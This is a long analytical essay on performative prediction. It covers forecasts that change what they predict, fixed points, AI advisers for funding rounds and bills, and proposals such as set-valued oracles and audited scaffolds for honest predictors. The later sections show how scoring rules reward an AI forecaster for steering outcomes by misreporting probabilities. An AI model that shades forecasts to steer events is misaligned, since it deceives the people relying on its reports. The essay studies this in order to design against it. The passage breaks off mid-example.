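In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that such a solution exists under quite general conditions. For a single probability, a picture is enough to prove it. Draw a square with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains every point where the two are equal. The reaction function is a curve from the left edge to the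 right edge. At the left edge the announced probability is 0, so the curve can't be below the diagonal, and at the right edge the announced probability is 1, so the curve can't be above it. If you can draw the curve without lifting the pen, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point. (For events with more than two outcomes, a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer gives the same result.)

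Simon considered voters who join the likely winner and voters who rally to the likely loser. A pollster who understands both reactions can publish a figure that matches the eventual vote, even though it differs from the pollster's private estimate. Similarly, an adviser on the audit bill who privately expects 90% should publish 56.25%. This is honest because 90% is the chance if no forecast is published.

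Grunberg and Modigliani thought that forecasters would normally know enough to do this. According to *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026), they reasoned that anyone who can predict an event privately must already know how people form expectations and act on them, and therefore how they would react to a public forecast. This seems too optimistic for an AI adviser. The adviser can learn how often similar bills pass from past bills that nobody forecast, but it can learn little from them about how a committee responds to a published forecast that a bill has a 30% chance of passing.

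### When no forecast is correct

The proof fails if the curve jumps. Suppose opponents kill the bill whenever the forecast is above 50%, and it is certain to pass otherwise. Any forecast above 50% is then wrong because the bill fails, and any forecast of 50% or less is wrong because it passes. The adviser's best forecast is 50%, which is off by 50 points. A committee chair who only wanted to embarrass the adviser could produce the same pattern.

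Real groups of opponents rarely share one exact threshold. If their thresholds are spread evenly, so that the bill's chance falls steadily from 100% at a forecast of 45% to 0% at a forecast of 55%, the curve has no jump and 50% is correct. But a slightly different forecast would be well off, since announcing 51% would give the bill a 40% chance. Repeatedly correcting the forecast doesn't work here either, even though a correct forecast exists. An adviser who starts at 40% finds that the chance is 100%, announces that, finds that the chance is now 0%, and alternates between the two from then on.

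Harel collects several objections to the assumption that reactions are continuous. For example, a candidate's share in a town with ten voters can take only eleven values, newspapers round their figures, and shoppers treat $40 as much more than $39.99. Harel also cites the sociologist Richard Henshel's suggestion that the 1954 theorem, though logically sound, might not apply to anything.

For probabilities, most of this matters less than it seems to. The chance of winning an election can take any value from 0% to 100%, even though votes come in whole numbers. Rounding also usually adds little error. If an adviser on the original audit bill can publish only whole percentages, they announce 56%, and the chance is 56.4%. In general, if the curve drops as it passes the diagonal, some forecast has an error of about half the drop or less. For example, a drop from 60% to 40% at a forecast of 50%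 leaves an error of 10 points.

A jump in the curve can rule out a correct forecast only if it is downward, meaning that the abrupt reaction to a higher forecast is self-defeating rather than a bandwagon. If a higher forecast never lowers the event's probability, a correct forecast exists even if the curve has jumps, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, and since it can only jump upwards, it can't get below the diagonal without meeting it.

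Harel's other main objection is that people react creatively. For example, an astronomer might predict that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, and an engineer might then invent a way to deflect it that nobody could have foreseen. This is a problem for someone who must say whether the asteroid will hit, but an adviser who gives probabilities can include the chance that somebody finds a way to stop it. Creativity makes f hard to estimate, particularly since the forecast may prompt the invention, but some probability could still be correct.

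Even with the opponents who share one threshold, an adviser can be accurate in a weaker sense, on average over many such bills. It could toss a coin for each bill to decide whether to announce 50% or 51%. About half of the bills would then pass, consistent with forecasts of about 50%, although each forecast would be wrong given the reaction to it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can always achieve this average accuracy, however people respond, but also shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable. In this example, the adviser achieves accuracy by causing half of the bills to fail, when all of them would have passed if it had always announced 50%.

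### Several correct forecasts

Self-fulfilling reactions complicate prediction because they can make several different forecasts correct. Harel concludes that they pose no special problem, since they can only help a forecast come true, but this is right only as far as accuracy goes.

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Their reaction function also suits an AI lab that is trying to raise money from investors who each want to join only if others do. Let p be the announced probability that the lab completes its funding round this quarter, and let

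f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so all three are fixed points. If the adviser announces 10%, most investors stay away and the chance is 10%, but if it announces 90%, they join and the chance is 90%. More research on the lab's finances can't settle which forecast to announce, because even an adviser who knew exactly how every investor would react would have three correct ones to choose from.

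Even the incorrect forecasts between 10% and 90% miss by at most 5.4 points. Announcing 30%, for example, gives a chance of 24.6%. The adviser could therefore give the round almost any chance in that range and still look roughly right.

This can happen only if the forecast strongly influences the event. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that there is only one fixed point if a change in the forecast always changes the event's probability by a smaller amount. In the funding round, that condition fails around 60%, where raising the forecast by one point raises the chance by about 1.2 points. Few forecasts about AI are likely to have this much influence today. But with 2,000 readers who each respond as in the previous section's example, α would be 1 and every announcement would be correct.

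The three fixed points also behave differently when the adviser updates its forecast. Suppose that each week it announces the chance that its last forecast produced. If it starts at 62%, it reaches 73% after ten updates and keeps climbing towards 90%. If it starts at 58%, it reaches 43% after ten updates and keeps falling towards 10%. The fixed point at 60% is unstable because small errors grow there, while those at 10% and 90% are stable because small errors shrink. A fixed point is stable if the slope of the reaction function there is between −1 and 1 (it is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%) and unstable if the slope is above 1 or below −1.

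An unstable forecast is still correct if the adviser announces it once and everybody reads the same number. It is a poor choice in practice because a headline that rounds it, or a small error in estimating f, can start a drift toward one of the others. That leaves the adviser to choose between 10% and 90%. The lab would prefer 90%, and a rival competing for the same investors would prefer 10%. An adviser trying to maximize an accuracy score will usually do best by announcing one of the extreme fixed points, as a later section explains.

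Economists ran into the same problem in the 1980s in models with several "sunspot" equilibria, which *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites as an example of how the 1954 results keep returning. In such models, an irrelevant public signal, such as the number of sunspots, can determine which outcome occurs if everyone expects it to. An AI forecast that many investors read could have the same effect even if it contained no information about the lab.

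Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe two attitudes to such influence, which they take from the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. On the "appraisal" view, influence can be good, and forecasters may consider its effects. On the "mitigation" view, they should model people's responses and adjust for them to counteract the influence. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first lets values shape models in ways that undermine their credibility and the second may lose real benefits. Multiple fixed points also complicate mitigation, because the adviser on the funding round must still choose which one to announce even though it has modeled the responses perfectly.

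### Leaving the choice to retraining

Machine learning practitioners usually let repeated retraining determine which prediction they end up with. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues' 2020 paper, a bank's model labels some customers as risky, the bank charges them more interest, and more of them default. The bank then retrains the model on the new defaults, which changes the interest rates again.

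Perdomo and colleagues distinguished two goals for this process. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if its loss, measured on the data that it produces, is the lowest that any model could achieve. For a single probability under a strictly proper scoring rule, the performatively stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. (The term covers the fixed point at 60% too, although repeated updates move away from it.)

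Stable and optimal forecasts can differ even in simple cases. On the audit bill with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, the stable forecast is 56.25%, with an expected Brier loss of 0.2461. Announcing 54.5% has a slightly lower expected loss, 0.2455, although the bill's chance would then be 57.3%. The gap can be much larger, and Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that an accurate predictor can have the highest loss of all. A correct forecast of 50% still has a high loss because the event is as likely to happen as not, while an incorrect forecast may make the outcome nearly certain.

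Kehrenberg and colleagues explain why stable models are easier to work with. A developer can check that a model is stable using only the data that model produces, but checking that it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model on the data each of those would produce. Repeated retraining also finds a stable model quickly if people's responses are smooth enough and not too strong.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a system that reaches its forecasts in this way could be safer, because it doesn't select among the fixed points to serve any goal. This removes one motive for steering, but the result isn't neutral, because the starting point determines which fixed point the system reaches. In the funding round, the lab probably won't be able to pay for its next model if the first forecast is 58%, but probably will if it is 62%. Whoever sets the first forecast is choosing between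 these outcomes, perhaps without realizing it.

### What is wrong with a forecast that makes itself true

A correct forecast can still be open to criticism. King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling prophecies typically rest on a "process mistake", in which people treat something as independent of their own activity when it isn't. If the adviser announces 10% and the round collapses, the adviser can say that it was only predicting, and the investors can say that they were only relying on a prediction. Neither meant the round to fail, so it is hard to hold anyone responsible.

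Their second complaint is that such forecasts hide errors. They imagine police captains who receive daily predictions of crime hotspots from software that, because of a bug, picks the locations essentially at random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots. The extra officers record more crime there, so the predictions come true and the captain gets no warning of the bug. Another captain changes which officers patrol the hotspots, but not how many. Recorded crime doesn't match the predictions, so this captain has a reason to look for the fault. A third sends officers away from the hotspots, which makes the predictions fail and also reveals that something is wrong.

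Understanding the influence doesn't always solve this. King and Mertens describe doctors who withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because they predict a poor outcome. Everyone involved knows that the prediction will lead to the patient's death, so nobody makes a process mistake. But if the patient could have recovered, nobody will find out.

The same applies to the funding round. If the lab's technology is excellent but the adviser misjudges it and announces 10%, the round fails, and the failure seems to confirm the adviser's judgment. A self-defeating forecast is less dangerous in this respect, because its failure gives people a reason to check it. Of the two problems King and Mertens raise, hidden errors seem harder to fix than the lack of responsibility, since someone can openly take responsibility for choosing a forecast.

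### Choosing by written criteria

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to make that choice explicit by splitting the adviser into two parts. A predictor learns to give the probabilities that a fixed body of evidence supports, and its training never rewards it for what happens after people read its answers. A separate program, called the scaffold, decides what to publish. Before publishing a figure q, the scaffold checks whether the predictor still gives q on the assumption that q is the published forecast. This is the fixed-point condition again, and Bengio and colleagues note that several figures may satisfy it, or none.

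If several figures pass, the scaffold must choose among them by "explicit, audited criteria". The paper's examples include how well the forecasts match known data, how nearly they satisfy the fixed-point condition, and which figure has the lowest predicted probability of causing a specified harm. If no figure passes, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest.

The division has a clear advantage over leaving the choice to a single network, because outsiders can read the criteria and object to them. But most of the criteria don't help with the funding round. The figures 10%, 60% and 90% all satisfy the fixed-point condition exactly, so that test can't separate them, and data on past events usually won't either. The harm criterion can separate them, but only after someone has decided what counts as harm. One person may worry about the jobs lost if the lab fails, and another about a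 dangerous model it could build if it succeeds. Bengio and colleagues leave that decision to the designers and call it a very difficult normative question.

When no figure would prove accurate, publishing the one with the smallest error can also decide the outcome by accident. In the earlier example, opponents kill the audit bill whenever the forecast is above their threshold. If the threshold is 55%, the closest figure is 55%, which is 45 points too low, and the bill passes. If the threshold is 45%, the closest whole percentage is 46%, which is 46 points too high, and the bill dies.

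Readers may also react differently to a forecast once they know the criteria used to choose it. King and Mertens argue that a "prediction" is no longer really a prediction if everybody understands that it was made to bring about its own truth. That seems right about the word, but an openly chosen forecast could still come true. Investors who know that the adviser picked 90% over 10% to help the lab still have a reason to join if they expect the others to join. But they might also discount the figure. The adviser would then have to work out f for readers who know how it chooses, and 90% might no longer be a fixed point.

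### Reporting a set instead of a number

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) tries to remove the choice among correct forecasts by having the system announce a set of probabilities, determined by a rule fixed in advance. Heitzig accepts that forecasts have influence, since people ask for them in order to act on them, but worries that a capable system could use any freedom to choose among correct answers to promote outcomes it happens to favor. Asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer would also avoid the choice, but Heitzig objects that this describes a world the reader isn't in.

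In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors also read the answer. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that figure correct, though 80% is unstable. If she gets no answer, the chance is 40%.

When the system announces a set C, it is not enough to require that the resulting probability lie in C, because the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets that requirement. The requirement also doesn't settle which set to announce, since {10%} and {90%} both meet it and neither contains the other. Nor does it account for how readers respond to a set. A founder who hears "somewhere between 10% and 90%" may decide that the truth is near 90% and act on that.

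Heitzig therefore requires more. Take every way in which a reader could narrow C down to a smaller set C′, and work out the probability f(C′) that would result if the reader acted on C′ as though it had been the answer. All of these probabilities must lie in C, and C must contain nothing else:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The narrower sets include the empty set, which stands for no answer at all. The baseline f(∅) is therefore always in C.

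Several sets may meet this condition, but one of them is always contained in all the others, and the system announces that one. We can see why by building it up from nothing. In the startup example, the baseline of 40% must be in the set. Announcing 40% alone would give a chance of 31%, so 31% must be in the set too. Announcing 31% alone would give 23%, and announcing 31% and 40% together would give 27%, so both of those belong as well. At each step the condition forces the new values in, so every set that satisfies it must contain them. (With infinitely many steps the set may also need the values that the sequence approaches, which Heitzig handles by allowing only sets that include their own limits.)

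For the startup, the result is every value from 10% to about 26%, plus some isolated values such as 27%, 31% and 40%. This set is awkward to report to a founder, and it leaves out 80% and 90% because a process that starts from 40% drifts down to 10% and never reaches them. Heitzig offers a variant that must include every single-number fixed point, which gives the whole range from 10% to 90%.

The proposal becomes much simpler if the answer has to be an interval. Suppose that f is continuous, that a higher forecast never lowers the probability, and that announcing a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the individual figures in it would. Heitzig proves that the smallest self-consistent interval then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach from there. With a baseline of 40% and a fixed point at 10%, the system announces "10% to 40%". It can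 find this interval by following a single sequence of numbers, like the one at the start of this section.

Heitzig's rule achieves its purpose of leaving the system nothing to choose once the designers have settled the form of the answer. The designers still choose between the smallest set and the variant with all the fixed points, but they do so in advance and in public. Heitzig therefore presents the rule as a candidate for the written criteria that Bengio and colleagues ask for, but notes that their scaffold publishes one answer rather than a set.

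But this rule can still do harm, even though it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Heitzig gives a formula for how the founder and her investors react to a range, in which uncertainty pulls the outcome back towards 40%. By that formula, the startup has a 22% chance of success if the system announces "10% to 40%", compared with 40% if it says nothing and 90% if it announces 90%.

The answer can also depend heavily on the baseline. In the funding round, if readers react to ranges in the moderate way that the theorem requires, a baseline of 59% gives an answer of 10% to 59%, while a baseline of 61% gives 61% to 90%. Nobody could estimate the chance of a funding round without a forecast to within two points, so near an unstable fixed point the rule leaves the answer almost to luck instead of to the system's discretion.

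The announced range can also be too wide, even when only one forecast is correct. On the audit bill with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, a higher forecast lowers the probability, so Heitzig's theorem doesn't apply, but the construction still works. It starts at the baseline of 90%, has to include 36%, and stops there, assuming the same moderate reaction to ranges. The system would announce "36% to 90%" even though 56.25% is the only correct single forecast. For reactions like this one, the single number is clearly better. A set makes more sense when several forecasts would be correct and no one has the authority to choose among them.

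All of these methods require knowing f, and a set-valued answer can require knowing more of it. There are 101 forecasts in whole percentages but 5,151 intervals with whole percentages at both ends, and people may react differently to each. The interval theorem avoids most of this work, but only if its assumptions about readers hold, and checking them requires knowing how readers react to ranges. Heitzig lists estimating f as an open problem, because people can observe only the outcome that follows the answer the system actually gives.

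## Why a good record may show influence instead of foresight

Someone who trusts an adviser because of its track record is relying on an argument like this one:

1. The adviser's forecasts were accurate because it could see what was going to happen anyway.
2. An adviser who can see what is going to happen anyway gives good advice.
3. Therefore, an adviser with accurate forecasts gives good advice.

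The argument is reasonable for weather forecasts, or for a tournament whose organizers keep the forecasts private. When forecasts change events, both premises can be false. An adviser may be accurate because people made its forecasts come true. An adviser with real foresight may still give harmful advice, because knowing what will happen under current plans isn't enough to know which plan would be better.

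### Two ways to lower the loss

With f(p) in place of a fixed probability, the expected Brier loss is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The squared gap, (p − f(p))², is zero for any self-consistent forecast. The remainder, the event's own uncertainty, is 0.25 at even odds and zero when the outcome is certain. An adviser without readers can't reduce this uncertainty. If a committee vote is a toss-up, the adviser's expected loss is at least 0.25, even with perfect judgment. An adviser whose readers can sway the committee may lower the loss by making either result more likely, even if it knows nothing about the committee.

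*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives an extreme case in which the event's probability always ends up one percentage point away from the forecast. An adviser who announced 0% every time would have an expected loss of only 0.01, whatever the events were.

The survey *Performative Prediction* divides the loss differently, into the loss the forecasts would have had under existing conditions and the change caused by people responding to them. Separating the two makes it easier to see what an adviser knows, as three invented advisers illustrate.

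### Three advisers

Adviser A forecasts whether AI labs will complete their funding rounds. Each round has an even chance of being completed, A honestly says 50%, and nobody reads the forecasts. A's expected loss is 0.25 per forecast.

Adviser B covers similar rounds but knows nothing about the labs. It tosses a coin for each round and announces either 90% or 10%. Investors follow B so closely that a round's chance of success becomes whatever B announced. The squared gap is therefore zero, and the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. B is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as it says. Nine in ten of the rounds it rates at 90% succeed, and so do one in ten of those it rates at 10%.

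Adviser C warns a company that its new coding agent has an 80% chance of deleting a customer's data this month. This is the true chance if the company does nothing. The company responds by fixing most of the problem, and the risk falls to 20%. C's expected loss is 0.6² + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.52, about twice what it would have lost by saying 50%.

| Adviser | Expected loss if nobody responded | Change from people's response | Expected loss |
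|---|---|---|---|
| A (unread) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B (obeyed) | 0.41 | −0.32 | 0.09 |
| C (heeded) | 0.16 | +0.36 | 0.52 |

B has the best track record of the three and C has the worst, but their order by usefulness is the reverse. For every 100 such warnings, C prevents about 60 incidents. A has no effect. Half of B's rounds succeed, just as they would have without it, but a coin flip now determines which half, so whatever ability investors had to pick out the better labs goes unused.

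The losses without a response reflect more fairly what each adviser knows. A and C both reported the true chance, and C's loss is lower only because an event with an 80% chance is less uncertain than one with even odds. B's 0.41 is the expected loss from guessing 90% or 10% on events with even odds.

B is an extreme case because its readers obey it completely. In the straight-line model with a baseline of 50%, its expected loss is 0.41 − 0.32α, so it beats an honest forecast of 50% only if the strength of influence, α, is above 0.5. Weaker influence can still make a record look better, and an adviser with some real skill would benefit from both.

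### Why outcomes can't distinguish B from a seer

Imagine a fourth adviser, a true seer. Half of the labs it covers have a 90% chance of completing their rounds and half have a 10% chance, whatever anyone announces, and the seer knows which are which. Over 1,000 rounds, its record would typically look like this:

| Forecast | Completed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 450 | 50 |
| 10% | 50 | 450 |

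B's record would typically look the same. Any statistic that uses only forecasts and outcomes, such as the Brier loss, the log score or a calibration test, will therefore be the same for both advisers, apart from chance variation. Collecting more rounds doesn't help tell them apart, because the proportions are the same for both. Perdomo remarks in *Revisiting the Predictability* that an observer of such data might conclude that the forecaster has no influence and is "just a great predictor".

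Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that comparing similar labs generally can't show whether a forecast influenced the outcome if the same facts always lead to the same forecast. Suppose that B, instead of tossing a coin, gives 90% to every lab founded before 2023 and 10% to every other lab, and the older labs then raise more money. An analyst can't tell whether investors care about age or about B's forecasts, because no older lab received a forecast of 10%.

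Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the effect of forecasts can be worked out if the forecasts vary at random among similar labs. An analyst who watched B toss its coin could therefore work out the effect of B's forecasts, because the toss doesn't depend on which labs are good. Someone with only B's published record couldn't do this, because the record doesn't show that B used a coin.

The missing observation is what happens to similar rounds when investors see a different forecast, or none. Suppose both advisers seal 20 forecasts until the rounds are over. The seer should be on the right side of 50% about 18 times and B about 10 times. B would get 18 or more right only about once in 5,000 attempts. (A later section covers practical ways to collect such evidence.)

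Sometimes the evidence is available without an experiment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests looking for decisions doctors made without access to an AI prediction, or patients they treated despite a bleak one. Such cases are useful, but they provide weaker evidence than hiding forecasts at random, because a doctor who overrides a bleak prediction has probably seen some reason for hope.

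Even a good experiment can't show whether a forecast changed the outcome in an individual case. Of every 100 rounds to which B gives a 10% chance of success, about 90 fail, when only about 50 would have failed without the forecast. B's forecasts caused at least 40 of the failures, but nobody can tell which ones. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) calls a self-fulfilling prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it only changes how the same outcome comes about. Someone looking back at a single case usually can't tell which kind it was.

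Forecasts can also influence the people who decide what happened. Whether a lab has completed a funding round is a matter of record, but a panel of judges may have to decide whether a model "matches human researchers", and they may have read the adviser's forecast. *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* raises the same problem in mental health, where a clinician's later assessment isn't an independent check on an AI's diagnosis if the clinician has already seen it. Anyone sealing a forecast therefore has to hide it from the judges too.

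### When the accurate forecast is the worse one

A critic could say that C's warning was simply a bad forecast, since C should have expected the company to fix the problem. Suppose that the company works harder the higher the forecast is:

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.75p.

The only self-consistent forecast is 0.8/1.75, or about 46%. If C announces that, the company does just enough to bring the risk down to 46%, and C's expected loss falls from 0.52 to about 0.25. But the alarming forecast would have cut the risk to 20%, so C's better score comes with about 26 more incidents per 100 forecasts.

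*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) describes this as a tension between forecasting outcomes and improving them. If a predictor correctly identifies people at high risk and they then get effective help, its predictions look wrong.

Zezulka and Genin's *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* discusses an example based on a Pittsburgh study of pneumonia patients. A model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors then used the model to admit only high-risk patients, they would send the asthmatics home, and many would do badly. A high-risk prediction would also be wrong, because the asthmatics would again get intensive care and do well. Someone who cared only about accuracy would have to predict a middling risk and hope this left doctors unsure enough that the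 results were middling too.

C still has reason not to exaggerate. By the formula, announcing 100% would cut the risk to 5%, with an expected loss of 0.95, the worst of any forecast. But the formula describes a company that takes C's figures at face value. Zezulka and Genin imagine employment caseworkers who notice that someone has adjusted their clients' risk scores to steer the caseworkers' decisions. The caseworkers then stop trusting the scores and allocate training places in ways that defeat the purpose. A company that caught C exaggerating might likewise ignore the next warning, even a true one. By announcing 80%, C honestly reports the risk if the company does nothing.

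### Is anticipating your own influence a kind of foresight?

Anticipating how people will respond to a forecast is also foresight, and sometimes it takes more skill than an ordinary forecast. To arrive at 46%, C must account for both the fault in the agent and how the company will react to each possible warning. That figure is also the right answer for a customer deciding whether to use the agent this month, or an insurer pricing the risk, because they want to know how likely an incident is once the company has responded.

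The company, by contrast, chooses its response, so it needs to know the risk with the fix and the risk without it. It can't get either from the 46% figure. The original warning was also ambiguous. Zezulka and Genin point out that a prediction of high risk can mean "unless you intervene" or "no matter what you do". C's warning meant that an incident was likely unless the company acted, but the Brier loss scored it as a forecast of what would happen after everyone had reacted. Part of C's poor score comes from this mismatch. Conditional forecasts, which a later section discusses, would let C give both risks.

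The objection also doesn't show that B has foresight, because an adviser can be accurate without anticipating anything when investors follow whatever number it gives. How much credit a record deserves for this kind of foresight therefore depends on how readers behave. An adviser may need no understanding to stay accurate if readers follow its forecasts, but it needs real understanding if they act against them, as the company does with C's warnings.

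### Accurate models that harm patients

An accurate prediction model can still do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those likely to live longest. A model that uses tumor growth rate correctly predicts that patients with slow-growing tumors will live longer. The hospital therefore stops treating patients with fast-growing tumors, even though those tumors respond best to radiotherapy.

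Suppose that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumors survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40% of those with fast-growing tumors survive with it and 20% without it. The new policy halves survival among patients with fast-growing tumors. The usual measure of the model's quality is its *discrimination*, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. If the two groups are the same size, discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the hospital has made one group worse off.

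Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can harm a group of patients when doctors use it to choose treatments, even though its discrimination (how well it separates higher-risk from lower-risk patients) stays the same or improves. The proof covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations, such cases also arose without unusually large treatment effects. The paper doesn't measure how often real hospitals use harmful models.

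Influence can also make a good model look less accurate. If a model identifies patients at high risk and doctors treat them successfully, its measured ability to distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients may fall. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. A company that dismissed adviser C for raising false alarms would be making the same mistake.

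Calibration is harder to maintain than discrimination. In the radiotherapy example, a model that gave patients with fast-growing tumors a 40% chance of survival was right before the hospital adopted it but wrong afterwards. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for choosing treatments. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or the changes made no difference to outcomes. Among the invented advisers, B is calibrated only when people act on its forecasts, and C only when they don't. An adviser that is well calibrated on both sealed and published forecasts probably has real foresight, but publishing its forecasts has probably changed little, unless the effects on different events cancelled out.

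The hidden errors that King and Mertens describe can also grow as conditions change. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The machines may improve enough to save many of the excluded patients, but the hospital would have no results to show it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to randomly selected caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This comparison measures the model's benefit directly, without relying on its accuracy.

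## Whether accuracy scores reward steering the outcome

Adviser B in the previous section scored well by accident. It chose its forecasts by tossing a coin, and investors made them come true. A forecaster that always chose the forecast with the best expected score could do even better. *Steering* means choosing a forecast partly for its effect on the outcome, whether or not the forecaster intends this in any human sense. Under the usual scoring rules, the best-scoring forecast for a forecaster with influence nearly always involves some steering, though often only a tiny amount.

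### The best report in a simple case

Suppose the baseline chance that an AI lab releases its next model by June 30 is 60%, and an adviser influences the date with strength α = 0.5. In the straight-line model,

f(p) = 0.6 + 0.5(p − 0.6) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

The only correct forecast is 60%. The expected Brier loss, (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)), multiplies out to p² − 2p·f(p) + f(p). Substituting f(p) gives

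0.30 − 0.10p.

The expected loss keeps falling as p rises, so a report of 100% scores best. The chance of a release is then 80%, and the expected loss is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the honest report of 60%. Reporting 100% adds 0.04 to the loss because the forecast is 20 points too high, but it subtracts 0.08 by making the release easier to predict.

If α is only 0.2, the expected loss is 0.6p² − 0.76p + 0.48, which is lowest at p = 0.76/1.2, or about 0.633. The adviser reports 63.3%, the chance rises to 60.7%, and the loss falls by less than 0.001. In general, when α is below 0.5, the best report is

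b + α(b − ½)/(1 − 2α),

or the nearest possible probability if this is below 0 or above 1. With a baseline of 60%, the results are:

| Influence α | Best report | Resulting chance | Expected loss (honest: 0.2400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.2400 |
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 60.1% | 0.2399 |
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% | 0.2393 |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% | 0.2378 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.2320 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.2000 |
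| 0.8 | 100% | 92% | 0.0800 |

The incentive to steer is negligible when influence (α) is weak, but it grows very quickly as α rises. As long as the best report is below 100%, the gain from steering is α²(b − ½)²/(1 − 2α), so halving a small α cuts the gain to about a quarter. Someone comparing the records of an honest adviser and a steering one would need about 240,000 independent forecasts from each at α = 0.2 for the expected gap to be twice its standard error, but only about 420 from each at α = 0.5.

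The baseline also matters, because weak influence can produce a 10-point error when the event is already likely. If the release has a baseline chance of 87.5%, an adviser with α = 0.2 does best by announcing 100%, although this raises the true chance only to 90%.

When reactions are self-defeating, α is negative and the formula moves the report towards 50%. The best report on the earlier audit bill was therefore 54.5%, slightly below the correct forecast of 56.25%, because a more extreme report would have made the vote harder to predict.

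### Why honesty is a knife-edge case

Oesterheld and colleagues count a report as honest if it is a fixed point. They prove that no strictly proper scoring rule always gives an honest report the best score. For any such rule and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function whose only fixed point is that probability, but under which some other report scores better.

The proof starts with the case α = 1, where readers obey the forecaster completely and every report is correct. Even then, some reports score better than others. Under the Brier loss, a correct forecast of 90% has an average loss of 0.09, while a correct forecast of 60% has an average loss of 0.24. If α is slightly below 1 and the baseline is 60%, only a forecast of 60% is correct. But a forecast of 90% is wrong by so little that its average loss stays close to 0.09, still well below the 0.24 for 60%.

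This proof relies on very strong influence, but a small departure from the honest forecast usually lowers the expected loss even when influence is weak. In the release example with α = 0.2, raising the report from 60% to 61% raises the chance of a release to 60.2%. The report is then 0.8 points too high, which adds 0.00006 to the expected loss, but the outcome is also slightly more predictable, which subtracts 0.0004. The added loss grows with the square of the misreport's size, while the reduction grows in proportion to its size, so the reduction is larger when the misreport is small enough.

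For the Brier loss, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 must satisfy

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½).

The left side is the error in the report. On the right, f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function, or how many points the chance rises when the report rises by one point. The error is zero only if the slope at that report is zero or the report is 50%. Other scoring rules have at most one such neutral probability, which need not be 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for a smooth reaction function drawn at random from a distribution in which no exact value or slope has a positive probability, a best report between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being correct.

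That assumption excludes forecasts that nobody reacts to, for which honesty is exactly optimal. Most forecasts about AI today probably get almost no reaction, so the optimal report is only slightly dishonest. The theorem shows that exact honesty is rarely optimal, but it doesn't show how large the errors are.

The exception at a baseline of 50% holds only when the forecast's influence is limited. The honest report has the lowest expected Brier loss when α is below 0.5, but above that, announcing either 0% or 100% gives a lower expected loss.

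### How large the misreport can be

The same equation limits the best report's error under the Brier loss to half the steepest slope of the reaction function, because a report can't be more than 50 points away from 50%. With a slope of at most 0.2, the best report is wrong by at most 10 points, as it was for the release with a baseline of 87.5%. With a slope of at most 0.5, the limit is 25 points.

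In simulations with straight-line reactions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the worst cases reach this limit for every α up to 0.5. Above 0.5, the largest error shrinks, to 10 points at α = 0.8, because readers make almost any forecast come true. But the forecaster's effect on the outcome keeps growing, so a smaller error doesn't mean the forecaster is steering less.

The best report can also be very far from the correct one. Suppose that readers follow the adviser almost completely, except that nothing it announces can raise a bill's chance above 80%:

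f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p for reports up to 80%, and f(p) = 0.8 for higher reports.

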